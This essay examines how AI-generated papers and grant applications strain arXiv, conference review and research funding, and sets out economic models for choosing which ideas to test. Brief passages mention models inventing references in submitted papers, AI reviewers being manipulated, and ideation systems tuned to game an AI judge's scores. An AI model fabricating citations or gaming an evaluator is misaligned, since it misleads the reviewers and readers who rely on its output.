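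In spring 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who explained the policy, said a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence". Examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Once the ban ends, authors must have their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. However, CERN Courier reports that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said this requirement would apply in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension.

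arXiv's ban targets something fairly easy to prove, and a made-up reference is good evidence that nobody checked the text. But authors can avoid the ban by running a program that looks up every reference, and the paper would be just as weak. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could enforce the rule on so many submissions.

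The fourth rule, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Rejected submissions count towards the limit. Boboris calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting.

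Submissions still rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, since submissions might have risen further without it. But the cap allows each person 24 papers a year, so it can do little about a surge that comes from many people submitting a few papers each.

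Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have more than two good results in a month. This is a fair objection to a permanent cap. But readers' time is also limited, and a researcher with five results can often combine them in one paper.

### Journals, disclosure and fees

Two journals that published many of the drug-safety studies have responded differently. *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped accepting such studies in July 2025. The publisher of *Frontiers in Pharmacology* began to require independent validation of results from public datasets. The ban is easier to apply, but it excludes the occasional study that finds a real danger. The validation rule requires evidence that a template can't supply, although referees then have to check the validation too.

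Many venues ask authors to disclose their use of AI. ICLR (2026) required this of both authors and reviewers, and held them responsible for whatever they submitted. Its organizers used software to search papers for references that did not exist. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real references whose foreign titles the authors had translated, so the organizers rejected a paper only after at least three people had checked it.

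Disclosure depends on honesty and reveals little about the quality of the research. If referees mark down papers for disclosed AI use, they penalize honest authors and teach others not to disclose it. Detection software can catch some undisclosed use. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track (28.2%) showed signs of AI writing throughout. Audits put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one mistaken result among the 969. But even a correct result doesn't show whether an author asked a model to improve the English or to supply an opinion.

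A submission fee would raise *c* directly, but it would deter people who are short of money more reliably than people with weak papers. A fee is meant to deter authors who expect to fail while being a small burden to those who expect to succeed, but authors are poor judges of their chances. At NeurIPS 2021, they typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. A conference could refund the fee for accepted papers, but if its decisions were as noisy as those at NeurIPS, the refunds would depend partly on luck.

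### AI systems as reviewers

Rules and fees are meant to reduce the number of papers. Another approach is to reduce the work of reviewing them. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, in addition to at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores, and people made all the decisions, as AAAI had promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

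The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It completed all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper.

To measure how well it found mistakes, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert one error into each of 783 copies of published papers. They compared the system with a single request for a review:

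| Type of error | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The test did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything as an error would have done well. A model decided whether each review had found the error. Errors that a model inserts may also be easier to spot than the ones researchers make.

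In a survey, authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, but respondents also found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only about 2,000 of the responses concerned AI reviews, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

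Of the committee members who responded, 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. The pilot therefore doesn't show that AI reviews improve decisions. For 2026, NeurIPS designed a more direct test that randomly assigns reviewers to work on each paper with or without a language model.

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer does give accept-or-reject verdicts. In 2024, its developers tested it with GPT-4o on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was about 65%. By the same measure, one NeurIPS committee's decisions matched another's about 67% of the time. The automated reviewer therefore predicted decisions about as well as a second committee would, which is a low standard. GPT-4o may also have seen the papers and decisions in training, since they were already public. The reviewer accepted 31% of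 the papers that the conference had rejected, about twice the rate of the second NeurIPS committee, which is a serious weakness when most submissions are poor.

If many conferences used the same model to review papers, they would share its mistakes. A good paper that one human committee rejects has a fresh chance at the next conference, but the same model might reject it every time. AI reviewers can also be manipulated, and some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would write to please the AI instead of improving the science. The same thing happened when developers tuned ideation systems to raise an AI judge's scores.

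Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford University and the company Together AI organized in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, though people could be co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three AI reviewers scored each complete submission. The reviewers ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the organizers had given them sample reviews from ICLR, according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest scores, and the committee accepted 48.

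This saved the experts from reading 174 papers, but it also means nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers missed. The committee turned down 31 even of the papers that the AI reviewers rated highly.

AI can also review papers before authors submit them. According to ICML, another machine-learning conference, a Google tool gave private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the conference's 2026 deadline, taking about half an hour per paper. Giving feedback at this stage keeps the AI out of the decision and lets authors fix real mistakes. It may also make weak papers look better, since authors can use the feedback to remove the flaws that referees notice first.

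### Evidence that good prose cannot replace

Referees can rely on a signal as long as faking it is nearly as hard as doing the work. Good writing no longer meets this standard, but some other kinds of evidence still do, at least partly.

If authors share their code and data, someone else can run the code and check whether it produces the reported numbers. This exposes invented results, and AI agents can do much of the work. But models have made code easier to write too, and a program can reproduce the reported numbers even when the comparison behind them is unfair, so a referee still has to judge whether the experiment tests the claim.

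Preregistration means publishing a hypothesis and an analysis plan before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and an AI agent can run thousands of tests. Preregistration does little for studies of existing public databases, because an author can search the data first and then register whichever hypothesis the data support.

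Replication, in which an independent team repeats a study with new data, is much harder to fake. Suppose one in ten hypotheses is true, and a study gives a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A positive result is then right 64% of the time, or 97% if an independent replication is also positive. A paper can't provide this support on its own, however well it is written. But a replication may cost as much as the original study, so it makes sense mainly for results that other people want to build on.

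Of the kinds of evidence a paper can offer, a machine-checked proof depends least on the author's prose or reputation. A mathematics journal could require a Lean file with every submission and ask referees to focus on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the theorem is worth knowing.

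## Deciding which ideas to fund and test

Unlike referees, who read about work that someone has already paid for, funders and heads of laboratories must choose with only a proposal to go on. They need to judge whether an idea is worth working on now (its pursuit-worthiness). An idea can be worth working on long before anyone has good reason to believe it.

### Worth testing or worth believing

In 1986 there was little evidence that fish oil would relieve Raynaud's phenomenon. But the capsules were cheap and fairly safe, and a trial needed only 32 patients, so the idea was worth testing. The claim that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain is far more credible, but no laboratory should spend money testing it again.

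Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also measured gravity for the US Coast Survey, treated the choice of which ideas to test as a problem in economics. In an 1879 note on the economy of research, he worked out how to divide a fixed budget among measurements so that the last dollar spent on each did equal good. He later applied similar reasoning to hypotheses, and argued that even an unlikely one may be worth testing first if a cheap test can rule it out. He also drew on the game of twenty questions to conclude that twenty skilful guesses may find what 200,000 stupid ones would miss. If each question halves the possibilities, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one object from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

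Larry Laudan drew the same distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) with his "context of pursuit". He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems so far, but may reasonably work on a rival that is solving new ones faster. John Dalton's atomic theory was such a rival in the early 1800s. It had many difficulties and fewer successes than the established chemistry, but it quickly explained why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight.

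If someone asks an AI judge only how plausible each hypothesis is, it will rank claims like the one about boiling water highest.

### Chance, value and cost

A simple rule for a laboratory with limited money is to rank ideas by

*p* × *V* / *c*

where *p* is the chance that the idea works, *V* is its value if it does, and *c* is the cost of the test. Take a safe idea with a 0.3 chance of success, a value of 10 and a cost of 1. It scores 3. A long shot with a 0.02 chance, a value of 500 and a cost of 5 scores 2, so the safe idea goes first. But if someone misjudges the long shot's chance as 0.04, it scores 4 and the order reverses.

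Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance of success from a 4% chance by reading a proposal. Past results are also a limited guide. If 100 similar long shots each had a 2% chance, four or more would succeed about one time in seven, making the chance look like 4% or better. The value of 500 is also a guess, usually by someone who wants the money, and doubling it has the same effect on the expected value as doubling the chance.

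An ideation agent's Elo ratings don't measure an idea's probability of success, its value or its cost. In an interview in Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, said he expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Trading these off is difficult because one hypothesis may be easy to test but minor, while another may be expensive and uncertain but far more valuable.

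The order can also change if the ideas are rival solutions to one problem and the laboratory will use only the best one that works. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, apply a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman worked out for such cases in 1979. It ranks each option by *V* − *c*/*p*, which is 250 for the long shot and 6.7 for the safe idea. The long shot now goes first because its success would make the other test unnecessary, while the long shot would still be worth testing after the safe idea succeeded. In this example, testing the long shot first raises the average net gain only from 6.94 to 6.96, and the laboratory must be able to afford both tests.

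### What a failed test is worth

The rule so far gives a failed test no value. If a failure teaches something worth *L*, the score becomes

(*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *L*) / *c*

If a failure of the safe idea teaches nothing, the long shot then matches the safe idea once *L* reaches about 5.1, which is only 1% of what the long shot would be worth if it worked. Long shots nearly always fail, so the value of what those failures teach can determine whether a long shot is worth funding.

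How much a laboratory learns from a failed test depends on how often the test detects a real effect. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the test never passes a wrong idea. If the test detects a real effect 80% of the time, a failure lowers the idea's chance of being right to about 8%. If it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to about 23%, and the laboratory has learned little for its money. Other laboratories can learn from the failure only if someone publishes it.

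Agrawal and colleagues point out that a failure can also improve predictions about other ideas. Even if a molecule is unlikely to work, a chemist might test it because nobody has tried anything like it, and use the result to re-rank thousands of related molecules. This is a reason to test some lower-ranked ideas, especially for a laboratory whose projects can share data.

### Why a community should not all back the favourite

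A ranking of ideas that suits one laboratory can be bad for a whole field, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist works on the approach that the evidence favours, each makes a defensible choice, but nobody is working on an alternative in case that approach fails.

Suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve one problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one and approach B a 30% chance, and a laboratory working on the right approach has a 30% chance of finding the solution. If all ten choose A, the chance that someone solves the problem is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>), or 58%. If six choose A and four choose B, the chance is 76%, the highest of any split. Splitting helps because the first laboratory on B adds nine percentage points and the tenth on A adds almost nothing.

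Kitcher also observed that ambition can help produce such a split. Suppose laboratories care only about credit, and those working on the successful approach have equal chances of getting it. With all ten on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the credit, and a laboratory that moves to B raises its chance to 9%. Laboratories keep moving until eight are on A and two on B. The field then solves the problem 72% of the time, compared with 58% if all ten work on A, the likeliest approach.

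Shared AI advisers could undo some of this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on an academic ChatGPT plan. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the model what to investigate, while those with a specific question more often asked it to refine or evaluate their idea. If ten laboratories ask the same model which approach is more promising, it may give them all the same answer. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI tools already cover a narrower range of topics, though most of those tools were not language models. A model could give better advice if it had information on how many other groups were working on each approach, but laboratories often keep that secret.

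### What free ideas do to the pace of discovery

Weitzman's 1998 model of economic growth treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900, so there are soon more possible combinations than people could investigate. Turning a combination into something useful takes money and work, so long-run growth in the model depends on society's capacity to process ideas.

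A laboratory faces the same limit on a smaller scale. If it has *I* ideas, can run *T* tests a year, and a share *p* of ideas work, its yearly discoveries are

*p* × min(*I*, *T*)

If a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one in ten leads to a discovery, it makes 10 discoveries a year. If AI increases its supply from 200 ideas to 200,000 of the same average quality, it still makes 10, because it can still test only 100. The extra ideas help only if the laboratory used to run out of ideas to test or can tell which ones are better.

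Agrawal and colleagues focus on the second kind of help. In their model, AI predicts each candidate's chance of success, and researchers test the candidates in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. They stop when one works or when the next isn't worth the cost of testing.

Suppose a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000, so any candidate with at least a 5% chance of success is worth testing. A crude predictor gives each of five candidates a 10% chance. If the laboratory tests them one at a time until one succeeds, it has a 41% chance of success, runs 4.1 tests on average, and expects a profit of about $205,000. A better predictor gives the same five candidates chances of 30%, 12%, 5%, 2% and 1%, which add up to the same total. The laboratory now considers only the first three worth testing. It still has a 41% chance of success, but it runs 2.3 tests on average and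 expects a profit of about $299,000.

Over many such projects, the laboratory's 100 tests a year would produce about 18 successes instead of 10. Better ranking therefore eases the limit in Weitzman's model without removing it. It also makes each test more valuable, so the laboratory has a reason to buy more testing capacity. Agrawal and colleagues warn that society may miss much of the benefit of AI unless someone pays for that capacity.

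Their model also helps decide whether to test ideas one after another or all at once. Testing the crude predictor's five candidates together would cost $250,000, while testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success would cost about $205,000 on average. But if each test takes two years, testing in sequence could take ten, which is a reason to test in parallel. When tests are fast, working in sequence is better, and it also lets each result guide the next choice. A field can get stuck with slow, parallel testing even when faster tests would be worthwhile, because it would have to reorganize its laboratories first.

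These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions rather than from data on how laboratories behave. One assumption is that a test never passes a bad candidate. The model covers only AI that searches a fixed set of options, such as molecules or protein sequences, and not systems that pose new questions.

### Computing power as the limit in AI research

AI research has this problem too, even though its experiments are programs. Gamble reports that computational fields are still limited by computing power and by the availability of good data and benchmarks. For an AI laboratory, *T* in the formula is mostly the number of training runs it can carry out.

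Suppose a team has 10,000 GPU-hours a week and a small experiment takes 10. It can run 1,000 experiments, so if its agents propose 5,000 ideas, four in five will have to wait. If the team ranks the ideas with a careful AI review that takes one GPU-hour per idea, reviewing all 5,000 uses half the budget and leaves enough for 500 experiments. The review is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the share of experiments that succeed.

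The best model's lead over human experts on *TasteVal*'s fixed problems suggests how much difference good choices can make. Agrawal and colleagues describe this kind of gain.

Unlike a discovery in drug research, one in AI research can also directly increase the capacity for testing. The automated search at Stanford nearly halved the time of a small training run, so the same machines could in principle do 1.8 times as many such runs, whereas a new leukaemia drug doesn't speed up the next clinical trial. However, an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and the large run needed to check may cost as much as thousands of small ones, so free ideas speed up AI research most where small experiments predict the results of large ones.

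### A growing backlog

Some evidence suggests that untested ideas are already piling up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

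The respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. That fits the priority rule, since AI may lower the cost of routine projects more than that of risky ones.

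The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Its backlog figures are also opinions, and scientists may misjudge why their lists grew. Most importantly, the study didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If many are good, every month's delay does harm and the case for more testing capacity is much stronger, whereas a longer list of mostly weak hypotheses does little harm beyond the time it takes to sort.

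Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) urges funders to pay for the capacity to test ideas. It suggests investing in automated laboratories and renting out bench space and machine time in public laboratories to researchers who want to test AI predictions. The US National Science Foundation has already put $100 million towards a network of automated facilities. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in this advice, because its agents become more valuable when people can test what they propose. The company acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

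### Limiting how many grants a person can seek

Funders also face a backlog, because researchers use language models to write grant applications. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), AI tools had enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since 25 September 2025, the agency has accepted at most six applications per principal investigator per year, including renewals and resubmissions. It also refuses applications that AI has "substantially developed", and can suspend or end a grant if it detects AI use after making the award.

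The cap is easy to enforce and stops the most extreme cases. But NIH says that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so the cap can't reduce the total by much. If 30,000 investigators each sent two applications instead of one, the agency would have 30,000 more to review, and no investigator would be near the limit. arXiv's limit on submissions has the same weakness. The NIH cap can also hurt a productive researcher with many collaborators, because an application with several principal investigators counts towards the limit for each of them.

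The ban on AI-written applications is harder to defend as a way of choosing which science to fund. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says the agency does not consider such applications the applicant's original ideas, and warns of plagiarism and other misconduct. Those risks are real, but where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it would help patients. The rule also doesn't make clear whether an applicant may take an idea from Co-Scientist and write every word of the proposal themselves. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires applicants to certify that the ideas are their own, but this relies on their honesty. NIH also forbids its reviewers to use AI for their critiques, even though AI has made applications quicker to write.

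### The cost of competing for grants

Even without AI, competing for grants takes up a lot of research time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which faculty at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time on proposals. Most of the effort that goes into a losing proposal produces none of the research that funders want.

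In this model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. A stronger proposal takes more time away from science, though writing it also sharpens the idea, which makes up for some of the lost time. If reviewers judge perfectly, everyone whose idea is above the cut-off writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough that people with worse ideas would be worse off matching it. The researcher at the cut-off gives up as much science as the grant makes possible. When there are fewer grants, the cut-off rises, and everyone still competing has to write a stronger proposal.

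Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with idea values between 0.25 and 1, most of them low. Their equations then give these results for perfect reviewers:

| | Average value of a funded project | Science lost to proposals, per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that funds the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition that funds the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Lottery among the top 45% that funds 15% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

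The tougher competition funds better projects than the lottery does, but it wastes so much of researchers' effort that the net gain to science from each grant is smaller. In the lottery, a good proposal gets only a one-in-three chance of funding, so researchers put a third as much effort into each one.

The result is worse if a grant also brings promotion or prestige, because researchers then work harder on proposals without changing which ideas win. If these rewards are worth another 0.25 to each winner, the competition for the top 15% loses 0.85 of science for every 0.81 it funds, so the funder would do better to distribute the money at random. Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste, because researchers gain less from perfecting a proposal when reviewers can't reliably tell it from other good ones.

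The model also suggests that easier writing may not save researchers time. Effort depends on the value and number of grants, so applicants may use any time saved to strengthen their proposals. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. The competition identifies good ideas partly because it is easier to write strong proposals about them. Language models could weaken that connection, as they seem to have done for papers.

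### Choosing partly by lot

A partial lottery still uses reviewers but makes their job easier. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a two-step version in which reviewers reject weak projects and the funder then draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced such a scheme in 2013. A three-step version funds the best projects outright and draws lots among those in the middle.

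One objection to lotteries is that they may damage public trust in research funding and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. Another is that they discard useful information about the quality of ideas. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst. If one idea were worth 500 and the others 10, choosing at random would sacrifice a lot of value, provided that reviewers could recognise the best idea. The NeurIPS committees' disagreement about the best papers suggests that they might not. Gross and Bergstrom also use invented values and assume that a lottery attracts the same ideas as a competition. In 2019, they knew of no study that had compared the two systems' efficiency in practice.

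A German foundation went further and held its lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) examines the foundation's program for new approaches to university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters each. It drew 500 at random and invited those applicants to submit full proposals. It received 461, and reviewers chose 152 to fund. The process cost an estimated €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if applicants had submitted full proposals from the start. The second estimate depends on how many applicants said they would still have applied.

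Of the applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% preferred a conventional process. Most thought a conventional process would be fairer and fund better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, but nobody knows how the 5,000 or so outlines that lost the draw would have compared. The projects were also about teaching, so the savings might not apply to laboratory research.

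A draw without any screening is especially easy to exploit with AI, because a model can write a 1,500-character outline in seconds. About one in twelve eligible outlines won a place in 2024. If people submitted ten times as many, each outline's chance would fall below one in a hundred, and the people who submitted the most would win the most places. Such a lottery therefore needs a strict limit on entries per person. The limit would do more good there than at the NIH, because it would stop people from gaining extra chances by submitting ideas that took them no effort.
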